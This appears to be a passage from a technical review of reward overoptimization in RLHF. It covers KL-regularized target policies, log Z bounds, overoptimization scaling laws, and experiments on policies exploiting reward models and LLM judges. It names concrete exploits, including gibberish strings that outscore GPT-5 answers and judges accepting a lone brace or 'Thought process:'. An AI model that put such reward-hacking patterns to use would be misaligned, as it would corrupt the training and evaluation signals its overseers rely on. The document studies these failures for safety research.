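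GX-Chen and colleagues change the target more directly. Their method replaces the reward of every output that scores above a chosen threshold with one that exactly offsets differences in base probability, so all these outputs are equally likely under the optimal policy. An output with a reward error of 1,000 then gets no more probability than one that scores just above the threshold, which removes the advantage of extreme errors. But the method also removes the penalty for being rare under the base model, so mis-scored outputs could dominate the policy if they outnumber the good ones.

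They tested the method with a learned reward model by training Qwen3-1.7B on conversational prompts and scoring the results with a second reward model not used in training. An ordinary policy-gradient method raised the training reward from 10.9 to 15.6, but raised the score on the second model only from 1.17 to 1.28, with standard errors of about 0.1. The two versions of the new method reached almost the same training reward and scored 1.45 and 1.60 on the second model. More diversity therefore went with higher scores on a separate measure, not with more exploitation of the training reward model. Exploration may be mostly beneficial when the reward errors the policy is likely to encounter are small. The experiment provides little evidence about outputs with probabilities as low as 10^−9, which neither method was likely to sample.

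*ARMOR* preserves diversity by adding to each group one correct response sampled from an earlier checkpoint, so the policy keeps training on answers it could already give. With a flawed reward model, this would keep ordinary outputs in every group even after a bad output had taken over, and a later correction to the reward could then reinforce them. But the method accepts only responses that the reward marks as correct, so an error already common in the earlier checkpoint could be added too if the reward wrongly accepts it.

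## Measured distance between trained policies and the exact target

Researchers can in principle measure how far from the tilted policy a real training run stops. The optimality gap is β·KL(q‖g), where q is now the trained policy and g the tilted one, so they need to estimate that KL divergence. Few studies have tried, because part of the calculation involves every string the model could write.

### The sum over all strings

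Only the last term of the earlier formula for this divergence is hard to estimate:

KL(q‖g) = KL(q‖b) − E_q[U]/β + log Z.

Researchers can estimate the first two terms by sampling responses from the trained model, scoring them and computing their probabilities under both models. But Z is a sum over all strings, with about 10^94 terms for responses of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000.

Z is also the average of exp(U/β) over the base model's responses, so it can be estimated from a sample. But the logarithm of a sample average underestimates log Z on average, and it can be far too low when rare outputs dominate the sum. At β = 10, the earlier class of worthless outputs, with base probability 10^−9 and a score of 1,000, makes log Z about 79.3. A million base-model samples would almost certainly miss that class and give an estimate of about 0.005 for log Z. A policy optimized only over ordinary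 outputs would then seem to have reached its target when it is 79 nats away.

### Bounds from one exact sample

Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, showed how to bound log Z from both sides. The idea is easiest to follow with a single string. Draw it from any convenient model p, called the proposal, and compute the weight

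w(y) = b(y)·exp(U(y)/β) / p(y).

The numerator of w(y) equals Z·g(y), so log w(y) = log Z + log[g(y)/p(y)]. Averaging this over strings from the proposal p gives log Z − KL(p‖g), a lower bound on log Z, while averaging over strings from the target g gives log Z + KL(g‖p), an upper bound. The two bounds meet only if the proposal matches the target.

Averaging the weights of K strings before taking the logarithm tightens both bounds. The upper bound then needs only one exact sample from the target, alongside K − 1 from the proposal. Sequential Monte Carlo tightens the bounds further. It extends K partial strings one token at a time, occasionally copying those with high weights and dropping those with low ones. Because only complete strings receive a reward, a learned "twist function" estimates how well the completions of each partial string will score. For the upper bound, the algorithm carries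 the exact sample through the same process and always keeps at least one copy of it. Both bounds converge to log Z as K grows.

The exact sample is hard to get. If the target multiplies each base probability by a number between 0 and 1, such as a classifier's output, rejection sampling can produce one by drawing strings from the base model and keeping each with that probability. With an ordinary reward, the acceptance probability has to be exp(U/β) divided by its largest possible value. In the example at β = 10, this rejects practically every ordinary string, and the first acceptance takes about a billion draws. The upper bound would therefore reveal the worthless class only after someone had already found a member of it.

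Zhao and colleagues tried a milder version of this problem, targeting stories that a toxicity classifier rated more than 99% likely to be toxic. Rejection sampling could take hundreds of thousands of draws, and importance sampling from the base model generally found no such stories. Sequential Monte Carlo with learned twists reached tight bounds, and also using the twists to shape the proposal cut the number of strings needed by orders of magnitude. Sampling with learned twists can therefore measure some targets that plain sampling cannot.

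### How close PPO came

They then used these bounds to measure how far trained policies were from the exact target on three tasks. Each target was the base probability multiplied by a score between 0 and 1, which is the tilted policy for β = 1 with the log of the score as the reward.

In the first task, a 33-million-parameter model trained on simple stories continued "Once upon a time, there was a", and the score was the classifier's probability that the result was toxic. In the second, GPT-2 Medium continued "I bought this", and the score was the probability that the text was a one-star review. In the third, an infilling task, the story model wrote 15 tokens to precede a given 10-token ending, and the score was the base model's probability of that ending. The infilling results are averages over 2,000 endings.

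The table compares PPO with distributional policy gradient (DPG), which trains a policy on samples from the target instead of on its own output. These samples were exact for infilling and approximate for the other two tasks. All values are in nats.

| Task | PPO, KL(q‖g) | PPO, KL(g‖q) | DPG, KL(q‖g) | DPG, KL(g‖q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic stories | 0.98 | 1.32 | 1.09 | 1.12 |
| One-star reviews | 1.04 | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.57 |
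| Infilling | 19.37 | 14.07 | 13.27 | 4.90 |

The two directions of KL divergence detect different faults. KL(q‖g), from trained to target, averages over the trained policy's outputs, so it is large when the policy often produces outputs that the target rarely would. It penalizes omissions less, so a policy that reproduces half of the target faithfully and drops the other half scores only log 2, or 0.69 nats. KL(g‖q), from target to trained, averages over the target's outputs, which makes it more sensitive to a region that training never found. If the policy gives the dropped half a probability of 10^−9, KL(g‖q) is 9.7 nats.

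On toxic stories, PPO came closer to the target than any of the five other methods in the first direction, the one its objective minimizes, but DPG covered more of the target. The review results are too noisy to rank PPO with much confidence, since its two values have uncertainties of 0.31 and 0.20. On infilling, PPO was clearly worse in both directions and missed far more of the target than DPG did (14.07 nats against 4.90).

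With β = 1, PPO's 19.37 nats on infilling is also its optimality gap. DPG reached 13.27, so PPO missed a policy that was about 6 nats better by its own objective. However, DPG had exact samples from the target, which RLHF normally lacks. The infilling task provides them because, when any text written by the base model is split in two, the first part is an exact sample from the target for the ending that follows it.

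So a trained policy can stop well short of the tilted one, at least on a hard task. But the experiments used small, old models writing short texts. The reward was also the logarithm of a score between 0 and 1, which cannot exceed zero. No output could have an enormous positive error, so the experiments did not test a heavy upper tail.

### Targets that are easier to measure

Later work has mostly avoided estimating log Z. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025), for example, replaces the reward with its quantile among the base model's responses to the same prompt. This quantile is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 under the base model, so Z is β·(e^(1/β) − 1) for every prompt and can be computed without summing over strings.

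In *BOND*, Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024) chose a different target, based on ranks. Best-of-N sampling draws N responses from the base model and keeps the one with the highest reward. They show that its output distribution is the tilted policy for a reward roughly equal to the logarithm of the rank, with β = 1/(N − 1). They trained a T5 model to write summaries in the style of best-of-8, and every 500 steps they estimated its divergence from that target in both directions, using 32 samples. Training on a mixture of the two divergences lowered both, but training on only one did not.

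Using ranks instead of raw rewards makes the target measurable because it removes the heavy tail. Best-of-N makes any response at most N times likelier, so best-of-8 samples from the worthless class at most about once in 125 million responses. With the quantile reward at β = 0.1, the class has a probability of about 10^−8. A policy could therefore match either target closely without coming near catastrophic Goodhart.

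Repeating best-of-N weakens this protection. *BOND* also has an iterative version, in which the trained policy periodically replaces the base model as the source of the N responses. Thirty perfect rounds of best-of-2 are equivalent to best-of-2^30 (about a billion), and the resulting policy would produce responses from the worthless class about two thirds of the time.

Another way to avoid log Z is to compare two policies that have the same target. Log Z then cancels, and the difference between their divergences is the difference between their objective values divided by β. Developers can calculate this from ordinary training logs if the logs record the unmodified objective. The comparison shows which checkpoint is closer to the target, but not how far away either one is. Gao, Shi and colleagues trained a nine-billion-parameter model to answer with one of four letters. It is a rare case of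 a modern model whose whole distribution has been calculated, which was possible only because there were four outputs to add up. No one appears to have published two-sided bounds for a modern model that writes full responses and is trained against a learned reward model.

### Reward per nat

There is also an indirect measure, which needs only average rewards and KL divergences from the base model. Take a trained policy q and choose the β at which the tilted policy g has the same average reward. The reward terms then cancel, leaving

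KL(q‖g) = KL(q‖b) − KL(g‖b).

The extra nats that training spends, compared with the cheapest policy of equal reward, are the distance between the two policies. If some other method gets the same average reward for fewer nats than training did, the saving is a lower limit on that distance. (This β need not be the one used in training.)

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) is the best-known comparison of this kind. Because human labels are expensive, Gao and colleagues used the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the measure of true quality. They labeled 100,000 comparisons with it, held back a tenth for testing, and trained smaller proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. Then they optimized a GPT-3-style policy against each proxy, with either PPO or best-of-n, and tracked how the 6-billion-parameter model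 scored the policy's outputs.

True quality rose at first and later fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the base model, these curves fitted the change in true quality:

best-of-n: d·(a − c·d)

reinforcement learning: d·(a − c·log d)

The constants a and c depend on the method and the proxy. The formulas imply that true quality returns to its starting value at 4 times the KL at which it peaks under best-of-n, and at about 7.4 times under reinforcement learning. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula from data with n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats. The reinforcement learning formula cannot hold near zero, where its slope is infinite.

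Reinforcement learning took far more KL than best-of-n to raise true quality and then to lower it. When Gao, Schulman and Hilton compared the methods at equal proxy reward, the results were much more similar, with reinforcement learning reaching a somewhat higher peak in true quality. Much of its extra KL therefore seems to have come from changes that had little to do with the reward. The researchers conclude that KL is a poor measure for comparing how much two methods have optimized. Some changes to a policy raise KL without affecting proxy reward or true quality, and a targeted change can alter behavior substantially while adding little KL. The low-KL policies in the heavy-tail theorems are an extreme example of such targeted changes.

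Most of these runs had no KL penalty. When the researchers added one, the policy got more proxy reward at a given KL divergence but no measurable improvement in true quality. The penalty acted much like stopping the run early. By the identity above, a policy with more proxy reward at the same KL divergence is closer to the tilted policy, so in this setup getting closer to the tilted policy increased the reward error without measurably improving true quality. The researchers warn that the result may be particularly sensitive to training settings. Its relevance to current systems also depends on how they implement the penalty, since common versions have the wrong gradient.

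Sessa and colleagues later reported that training Gemma models to imitate best-of-N gave a better trade-off between reward and KL than standard reinforcement learning algorithms did. The extra KL that Gao, Schulman and Hilton saw with reinforcement learning is therefore partly due to the algorithm, and a network can learn a policy that gets the same reward with less KL.

The finding that true quality rises and then falls has held up better. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) used a similar design with a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, 44-million-parameter proxies and 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. In some runs, true quality again peaked and then fell as selection became stronger. They also prove that for best-of-n and several related methods, true quality has at most one turning point as selection strengthens.

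Neither set of experiments provides much evidence about very rare errors. Even best-of-60,000 would produce an output from a class with base probability 10^−9 only about once in 17,000 responses. The observed decline in true quality came from errors common enough to appear in samples of this size.

### Samplers compared with trained policies

Best-of-n can be brought even closer to the tilted policy without any training. Khalaf and colleagues propose Best-of-Poisson, which draws a random number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds one, samples that many responses and keeps the best. If rewards are uniform between 0 and 1, the chosen response has a reward x with density

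(μx + 1)·e^(μ(x − 1)).

The tilted policy's density is proportional to e^(x/β), which has nearly the same shape as Best-of-Poisson's. At equal average reward, Best-of-Poisson's KL divergence from the reference policy exceeds the tilted policy's by at most 0.007 nats for any μ. By the identity above, this excess equals Best-of-Poisson's KL divergence from the tilted policy. PPO's 0.98 nats on toxic stories is about 140 times that bound, although the two methods had different targets and Best-of-Poisson generates many extra responses for every answer.

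Khalaf and colleagues argue that assuming uniform rewards loses little generality, since scores can always be converted to ranks. But when errors are heavy-tailed, the conversion changes the target completely, because ranks ignore how large the errors are. Best-of-Poisson is nearly exact for the rank-based target. With an average of 1,000 samples per answer, it would produce the worthless class about once in a million answers, while the tilted policy for the original reward at β = 10 would produce almost nothing else.

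Other samplers target the power distribution, which raises the base model's probability of each whole response to a power α above 1 and rescales. This is the tilted policy when the reward is proportional to the response's log-probability under the base model. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) approximates the power distribution by repeatedly rewriting a response from a random point onward, then accepting or rejecting the new version according to its likelihood. The method requires no training or checker.

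With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the sampler solved 74.8% of the 500 competition problems in MATH500, compared with 49.6% for ordinary sampling and 78.5% after GRPO training on similar problems. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems outside GRPO's training data, the sampler scored 57.3% and GRPO scored 53.7%. GRPO's responses clustered at the highest likelihoods. The sampler's were more varied, and it did better than GRPO with several attempts per problem. According to *Sample Where You Struggle* (2026), these figures are the best accuracy from a single random seed, so small differences between methods mean little.

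Accuracy does not measure how far either method was from its own optimum, so the result is not evidence that sampling comes closer to an ideal policy than reinforcement learning does, though it is sometimes read that way. GRPO was training for correct answers, not to match the power distribution.

In *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026) found that the samplers don't reach the power distribution with a realistic amount of compute. As α increased, the rewriting method became a hill climber, accepting almost only likelier responses. A sequential Monte Carlo version started with 64 partial responses, but within 64 tokens the weight was concentrated on about 8 of them, and the final responses had only 6 distinct beginnings. The likelihood of its output barely changed with α, though the target changes a great deal.

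A model trained toward the same target with a policy-gradient method gave more likely responses at higher α, as the target requires. Best-of-Poisson showed the opposite pattern. This suggests that training came closer to the target than sampling did, but the evidence is indirect because the samplers' own output probabilities are hard to compute. Each training run also used only one seed.

Matching the target distribution more closely helped one model but caused another to collapse. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the trained policy solved 78.4% of MATH500, slightly more than any sampler. On the base version of the same model, training collapsed to degenerate, very short responses, while the sequential Monte Carlo sampler scored 70.6%. Talwar and colleagues explain that the power distribution favors short responses because they have higher total probability, and that the samplers avoided the collapse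 only because they did not converge.

To illustrate how strong this preference can be, suppose one nearly empty reply has a base probability of 10^−9, and the rest of the probability is spread evenly over e^60 full solutions. At α = 4, the power distribution gives the empty reply about 10^42 times as much weight as all the solutions together. The exact optimum would therefore virtually always produce a reply that the base model almost never produces.

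In the real collapse, therefore, a policy with 7 billion parameters acquired a defect of its optimum by getting close to it. This is not an example of heavy-tailed error, since a log-probability cannot exceed zero. The collapse was probably also easy to reach, because the reward here comes token by token and slightly shorter responses tend to score slightly better.

Training can also provide most of a sampler's accuracy gain. *Sharpen Without Search* (2026) trained a model to imitate the power distribution. Choosing among sixteen candidates raised the untrained model's accuracy by 12.4 percentage points, while the trained model gained 11.6 points with a single response. Running the sampler on the trained model added only 1.6 points more. Inference-time methods are therefore not generally closer to their targets than trained policies. Best-of-Poisson is closer for rewards converted to ranks,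 but a trained policy seems to do at least as well for the power distribution.

### A region with base probability 10^−9

Suppose a policy matches the tilted policy on ordinary outputs but produces the worthless class only as often as the base model does. The table gives its true distance from the target in the running example.

| β | Class's share of the target | KL(q‖g) in nats | KL(g‖q) in nats |
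|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1.7% | 0.017 | 0.27 |
| 50 | 33% | 0.40 | 6.1 |
| 40 | 98.6% | 4.3 | 20.4 |
| 10 | almost 100% | 79.3 | 20.7 |

If the true distance is small, the policy cannot be avoiding a class of outputs that dominates the target, but a small distance is not reassuring when the target itself is bad. At β = 60, measuring in the first direction reveals almost none of the mismatch between the two. The difference is 0.017 nats, which is smaller than the uncertainty in most of the PPO measurements, yet the target produces worthless output 17 million times as often as the policy does.

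A small measured distance is weaker evidence still, because an estimate that misses the class brings both columns near zero at every β.

Averaging over prompts can hide large distances on a few of them, even when the estimates are right. An average distance of 0.1 nats over 10,000 prompts is compatible with a distance of 79 nats on twelve of them and a nearly perfect match on the others.

Average reward may reveal little about rare outputs. In a toy experiment, *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (Zhao, Brekelmans et al., 2025) trained DistilGPT2 to continue "This man is a" with at most two tokens, which made it possible to compute the total probability of a list of offensive words exactly. PPO and a simpler policy-gradient method reduced that probability quickly at first and then hardly at all, because the policy had almost stopped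 sampling those words. A method that used a second model to seek out low-scoring outputs pushed the probability much lower. All the policies had nearly identical average reward. Unlike these offensive words, the worthless class scores extremely well, but training is limited in the same way when the policy rarely samples it.

Searching for mis-scored strings offers a partial way around the sampling problem. Z is a sum of positive terms, so any single string y guarantees that

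log Z ≥ log b(y) + U(y)/β.

Someone who finds a string that the reward model scores far too high can therefore prove that the target is far from a given policy, without drawing that string from the base model. The score has to be very high, though. If the string's base probability is e^(−200) and its score is 1,000, the bound is 800 at β = 1 but −100 at β = 10, which is useless. Failing to find such a string proves nothing about log Z, because the total probability of a large region of similar strings is hard to infer from one of them.

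## Experiments on whether training reaches outputs the base model almost never produces

Training can exploit a mis-scored output only if the model can learn to produce it, starting from what the base model ordinarily writes. Researchers have tested how far training can move a model away from its usual outputs by comparing trained models with their base models, searching directly for strings that a reward model overrates, and planting known errors in a reward to see whether the model learns to exploit them.

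### How unlikely the learned tokens were

In *Sparse but Critical*, Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared Qwen2.5-32B with two versions of it trained on automatically checked answers. One version used DAPO, with no KL penalty and a looser upper clipping limit. The other, SimpleRL, used GRPO with tighter constraints. Each trained model answered AIME 2024 competition problems, and at every position the researchers compared its next-token probabilities with those of the base model given the same preceding text.

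The trained and base models nearly agreed at more than 83% of positions under DAPO and more than 98% under SimpleRL. Where they diverged strongly, the trained model's top token was still among the base model's top three in over 80% of cases for DAPO and over 90% for SimpleRL. About 5% of DAPO's top tokens at these positions had a base probability below 0.01, and almost none of SimpleRL's did. In a separate comparison on a 7-billion-parameter model, loosening the upper clipping limit made training promote such unlikely tokens to the top much more often.

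To see how much these changes matter, Meng and colleagues generated responses with the base model but substituted the trained model's token at positions where the two diverged. With SimpleRL, changing about 38 tokens per response raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 8% to over 25%, matching the trained model. With DAPO, changing about 280 tokens raised it to over 44%. Conversely, replacing 29 tokens in SimpleRL's responses with the base model's brought accuracy back down to 8%.

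Modest changes of this kind can together produce a sequence that is very unlikely under the base model, because the probabilities multiply. Suppose that at each of 38 positions the base model chooses a certain token 30% of the time and the trained model chooses it 90% of the time. The base model makes all 38 choices with a probability of about 10^−20, and the trained model does so about 2% of the time. The KL divergence is about 0.8 nats per position, or 30 nats in total. Training more rarely promotes tokens with base probabilities below 0.01, but five such tokens have a joint probability below 10^−10.

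Training made correct answers more common, but they were never rare, even if this particular sequence was. The base model already got 8% of its attempts right, so many other sequences must also lead to correct answers. The joint probability of 10^−20 would matter for a reward error that requires all 38 choices together, but in the substitution experiment accuracy rose gradually with the number of changed tokens, so each choice helped on its own.

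### New solutions or more reliable old ones

Researchers disagree about whether this kind of training ever produces solutions that the base model could not have found with enough attempts. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found the crossover described earlier, with trained models ahead on few attempts and base models ahead on many. They concluded that the base model can already produce all of the trained model's reasoning paths.

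Others have found the same crossover. *RL-PLUS* (Dong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reports that ordinary training raised pass@1 (success on a single attempt) but left pass@128 well below the base model's. Verma describes a Qwen3-14B run in which pass@1 rose by 2.1 percentage points while pass@64 fell from 0.667 to 0.633. Those pass@64 values match 20 and 19 problems solved out of 30, so the fall may be due to a single problem.

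A lower total doesn't rule out new solutions, because losses on some problems can outweigh gains on others. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) therefore retested only the problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, using another 256 attempts at each stage of training. A noticeable fraction became solvable, though luck explains some of this. If the base model has a 0.3% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it will fail all 256 attempts almost half the time. Given another 256 attempts without any training, it would solve the problem more often than not.

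The paper's second experiment is more convincing. When updates came only from problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's. Updates from problems with higher success rates could lower it, with larger declines at higher rates. On this account, pass@256 drops because the model trains too long on problems it can already solve, so the drop is weak evidence about whether it has learned to solve others.

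*Ring-Zero* (2026), which trained a trillion-parameter model by reinforcement learning directly from its pretrained state, found both effects in sequence. Pass@1024 rose early in training and then levelled off, while pass@1 kept climbing throughout. If that pattern is general, studies that compare only the first and last checkpoints can miss the early expansion, and longer training does not by itself produce more of it.

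The clearest case of new solutions comes from an artificial task. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) gave a model rule-based problems at five levels of difficulty and at most 256 tokens for each answer. At the harder levels, the ordinary way of applying the rules increasingly exceeded this limit, so the model needed a different strategy. With 64 attempts per problem, the pretrained model solved 50% of problems at the easiest level, 6.25% at the next and none at the remaining three. Even 1,024 attempts produced practically no solutions to the hard problems. After reinforcement learning, the model reliably solved them within 16 attempts.

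The levels probably helped. Success on easy problems gave training something to reinforce, and what the network learned carried over to problems it had never solved. This resembles the staged climb described earlier, with easier problems in place of smaller errors.

Part of the disagreement is about definitions. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) counts a capability as new only if the base model could not solve the problem in any number of attempts. But a language model that samples from its full vocabulary gives some probability to every string it has room to write, so, taken literally, this definition allows almost no new solutions. Asking whether training adds capabilities is therefore interesting only for a stated number of attempts. Current experiments use too few attempts to distinguish a solution with base probability 10^−4 from one with 10^−9.

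Outside help more reliably extends what a model can do. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) selects problems just beyond what the model can solve and adds a little guidance from a teacher, so that some attempts succeed and provide a reward for training. Dong and colleagues mix in correct solutions from other sources and give extra weight to tokens the model assigns low probability. Their trained models scored higher than the base model at every number of attempts they plotted.

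*SAGE* (Lee, Kang and Hwang, 2026) changes the KL penalty instead. It multiplies the base model's probabilities by a guide function that favors less explored continuations, for instance at points where the model is uncertain, and penalizes divergence from the result. This raised both pass@1 and pass@256 on mathematics benchmarks. The paper also restates a theorem that ordinary training limits a model's correct responses to those the base model already produces with noticeable probability. The artificial task seems to be an exception, presumably because the network generalizes from responses it samples to responses it doesn't.

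Current evidence suggests that ordinary training mostly makes outputs the base model already produces more likely, but also finds new solutions when easier successes lead toward them. These studies all used accurate checkers. When an output wrongly gets a high score only in its complete form, and milder versions of it don't score well, the situation is closer to training on hard problems without easier ones.

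### Searching for strings that a reward model overrates

Researchers can search for extreme reward errors directly instead of waiting for a policy to sample them. Kwa and colleagues searched for 133-token strings with high rewards under Starling 7B-alpha, one of the two reward models whose scores they had sampled. The best string scored 2.2377. Its log-probability under Llama 2 7B-chat was −1,339.7, so that model would essentially never generate it.

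The paper then considers a policy that produces this string 1% of the time and otherwise behaves like the base model. Its KL divergence from the base model is about 0.01 × (1,339.7 + log 0.01), or 13.35 nats. The reward gain is 0.01 times the difference between the string's score and the base model's average. The paper gives that average as 0.3329, which would make the gain 0.019, but it reports a gain of 0.0257. The reported gain is correct if the average was −0.3329, so the paper probably omitted a minus sign. With either average, the policy gains less than 0.03 in reward for a KL divergence of 13.35 nats.

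That gain is very small for the KL divergence it requires. If rewards are normally distributed, the same KL divergence allows an average gain of up to 5.2 standard deviations. To match that at 1% use, the string would have to score more than 500 standard deviations above average. The heavy-tail theorems require outputs whose scores grow faster than the logarithm of their rarity, but the search found an extremely rare string with an unremarkable score. This is evidence against heavy tails that training could reach in this reward model, because a search that directly targets high scores has a large advantage over a policy that must sample a string before it can learn from it.

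One search of about eight hours of computing can't settle the question, since a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10^600 strings of this length. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that a stronger method might find higher scores. A single string can also be far less probable than the set of similar strings around it. If e^1,300 similar strings scored equally well, their combined probability under the base model would be about e^−40, and a policy could produce one of them 1% of the time with a KL divergence of only 0.35 nats. The result also applies to only one reward model, which is now several generations old.

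*Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026) later found much larger errors in a newer reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B. It used reinforcement learning to train a policy solely to get high scores from that model.

| Input to the reward model | Average score | Share that beat GPT-5's answer to the same prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's answers | 17.48 | |
| Random strings | −3.42 | 0% |
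| Trained policy, token numbers unchanged | 33.64 | 97.6% |
| Trained policy, token numbers permuted | 43.78 | 100% |

The strings are gibberish, so almost all of the high score is error. Random strings scored poorly, so the errors come from specific patterns, which reinforcement learning found. The averages also show that the policy learned to produce a range of such strings, since nearly all its responses outscored GPT-5's.

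The reward model receives the policy's token IDs, either unchanged or randomly permuted, and interprets them with its own vocabulary. The policy's ordinary text therefore reaches the reward model as gibberish, so training starts from strings that a normal language model would almost never produce. The attack proves that badly overrated strings exist, but it doesn't show that RLHF on readable text would reach them.

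It also does not establish a heavy tail. The best strings scored about 26 points above GPT-5's answers. If each were as improbable as the string that Kwa and colleagues found, a policy that used them 1% of the time would raise its average score by about a quarter of a point and its KL divergence by 13 nats. The strings would be a serious problem for a policy that had already reached them, but a policy could exploit them at low KL only if the region they form is far more probable than any single string in it.

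Zhang and colleagues repeated the attack with a penalty on divergence from the starting policy, using Qwen3-1.7B, 5,000 prompts and a β of 1. A second reward model scored the decoded text as a rough check on quality. Under a KL penalty, the attacked reward model's score kept rising while the second model's score rose and then fell. Under Rényi penalties of order 2 and 4, both scores rose and flattened out, and the upper tail of the rewards was thinner. The comparison somewhat favors the Rényi penalties because a Rényi divergence of order above 1 is never smaller than the KL divergence, so the penalty was stronger in those runs at the same β. The tail under KL was heavier than a normal distribution's, but this is a much weaker property than being heavy-tailed in the theorems' sense.

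### Planted heavy-tailed errors

In an appendix to their paper, Kwa and colleagues deliberately built a heavy-tailed error into the reward. They trained Pythia 1B with PPO, treated a reward model's output as true utility, and added an error that depended on how often the word "the" appeared. They limited responses to 256 tokens and used a KL coefficient that adapted during training to keep the divergence near a target.

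Midway through training, the model wrote reasonable text with more uses of "the" than usual. Later it wrote little besides "the", and the proxy reward passed 10^9. Training had reached outputs that the base model would practically never produce. If 5% of ordinary tokens are "the" and tokens are independent, a 256-token response in which half the tokens are "the" has a probability below 10^−90.

The run reached this text because every extra "the" raised the reward. The base model often writes one more "the" than average, so at each stage of training the policy could already sample outputs typical of the next stage. This is an example of the staged climb in a real policy-gradient run. The run also ended at a much higher KL than the low-KL policies of the existence theorem, since writing such text every time means a KL divergence of around 200 nats per response. The appendix gives sample texts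 and the size of the proxy reward but no measurements of true utility or KL. Kwa and colleagues caution that the result depends on settings; clipping the rewards, for example, would have prevented it.

They also ran a simulation without a language model to see how much selection it takes for heavy-tailed errors to do damage. Each sample had a true utility with a standard deviation of 2 and an independent error, in most cases with a standard deviation of 1. They drew up to 65,536 samples, kept the one with the highest sum of utility and error, and repeated this 100 times. With normal errors, utility rose steadily with the number of samples. In five of six combinations with lognormal or Student-t errors, it rose at first and began to fall between 100 and 1,000 samples. With errors from the Lévy distribution, whose tail is so heavy that it has no finite mean, selection never improved utility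 appreciably. Heavy-tailed error can therefore dominate with far fewer samples than an ordinary training run uses, provided that the errors are already heavy-tailed in the range that samples reach.

Zhang and colleagues tested artificially heavy-tailed rewards in a more typical RLHF setup. They trained a policy based on Qwen2.5-1.5B with GRPO for up to 1,500 steps, using a half-billion-parameter reward model. They used a stronger reward model, which played no part in training, as a stand-in for true quality. To make the tail heavier, they raised the absolute value of each reward to a power of 6, 8 or 10 and kept its sign. At a power of 8, a reward of 1.5 becomes about 26 and a reward of 2 becomes 256.

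With the transformed rewards and a KL penalty, the proxy reward generally kept rising as the policy moved away from its starting point, while the stronger model's score rose and then collapsed. The two scores diverged less clearly with the original rewards. Under Rényi penalties of order 2 to 10, the stronger model's score usually rose and then levelled off.

This is the nearest published match to the predicted failure in a trained language model, but the collapse came as divergence from the starting policy grew, not at near-zero KL as in the theorems. The transformation also keeps every response in the same order, so it creates no new mis-scored outputs. It changes how much the top-scoring responses count, which gives any errors the small reward model already made at the top of its range more influence on training.

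A second version of the experiment added zero-mean random noise from a heavy-tailed Weibull distribution and produced the same pattern. If the noise is drawn afresh for every sample, each response's average reward stays the same, so the optimal policy is unchanged and there is nothing for training to exploit. A collapse under such noise would have to come from large random updates that damage the policy. This is a danger of heavy-tailed rewards, but it is different from catastrophic Goodhart, and it may have contributed to the first result as well.

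### Planted exploits with known base probabilities

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, varied how rare the mis-scored outputs were at the start of training, which none of the experiments with heavy tails did, though their rewards were only 0 or 1. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on mathematics problems, using the verdict of another language model as the only reward. Language models used as judges sometimes accept worthless answers, such as a lone opening brace or the words "Thought process:".

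Lyu and colleagues studied 14 of these patterns. The untrained policy produced them in only 19 of 174,760 responses, so the researchers raised the rates by fine-tuning the policy on its own correct answers, after replacing some of those answers with the patterns. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples. Before each run, they measured how often the policy produced a pattern and how often the judge accepted it. They multiplied these two rates by the 256 responses per step to get the pattern's exposure, which is the expected number of rewarded examples per step at the start of the run.

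The table covers 24 runs with planted patterns, which used four judges, and three control runs without planted patterns. A pattern counts as exploited if wrong answers of that type that the judge accepted rose by at least five percentage points in two consecutive evaluations.

| Share of each pattern in fine-tuning | Approximate samples per step | Patterns exploited within 300 steps |
|---|---|---|
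| None | Under 0.03 for all patterns together | 0 of 42 |
| 0.3% | 0.8 | 0 of 112 |
| 1.2% | 3 | 2 of 112 |
| 4% | 10 | 7 of 112 |

Nine more runs with three further judges bring the main experiment to 36 runs, and exploitation occurred in 12 of them. In all 12, the policy first exploited the pattern with the highest exposure. The judge's error rate alone correctly predicted which pattern would be exploited first in six of the 12, and the policy's initial rate alone did so in two. Six later runs used only two planted patterns, chosen so that the two rates gave different predictions, and exposure predicted the first exploited pattern correctly in all six.

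A judge's overall accuracy poorly predicted whether training would exploit it. One judge graded 97.9% of the policy's answers correctly, while its base model, also used as a judge, graded 93.3% correctly. On hard problems, training exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs but the less accurate judge in only one run. The more accurate judge accepted an answer consisting of a single brace on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the other judge.

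The time to the first exploit was close to inversely proportional to exposure. This agrees with the earlier calculation for exact gradients, in which a class with base probability p takes time proportional to 1/p to take over. No pattern with an exposure below 1.92 took over in the main runs, but that cutoff mostly reflects how long the runs were. Patterns took hold after 234 to 804 rewarded responses, and an exposure of 1.92 gives 576 over 300 steps.

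Extrapolating the relation far beyond the data gives a rough sense of scale. At the untrained policy's rate, and with a judge that accepts every pattern, collecting 234 to 804 rewarded responses would take about 8,000 to 29,000 steps. For an exploit with a base probability of 10^−9, it would take one to three billion steps. The estimate assumes there is no gradual path to the exploit, which is reasonable for a lone brace but wrong for a count of the word "the".

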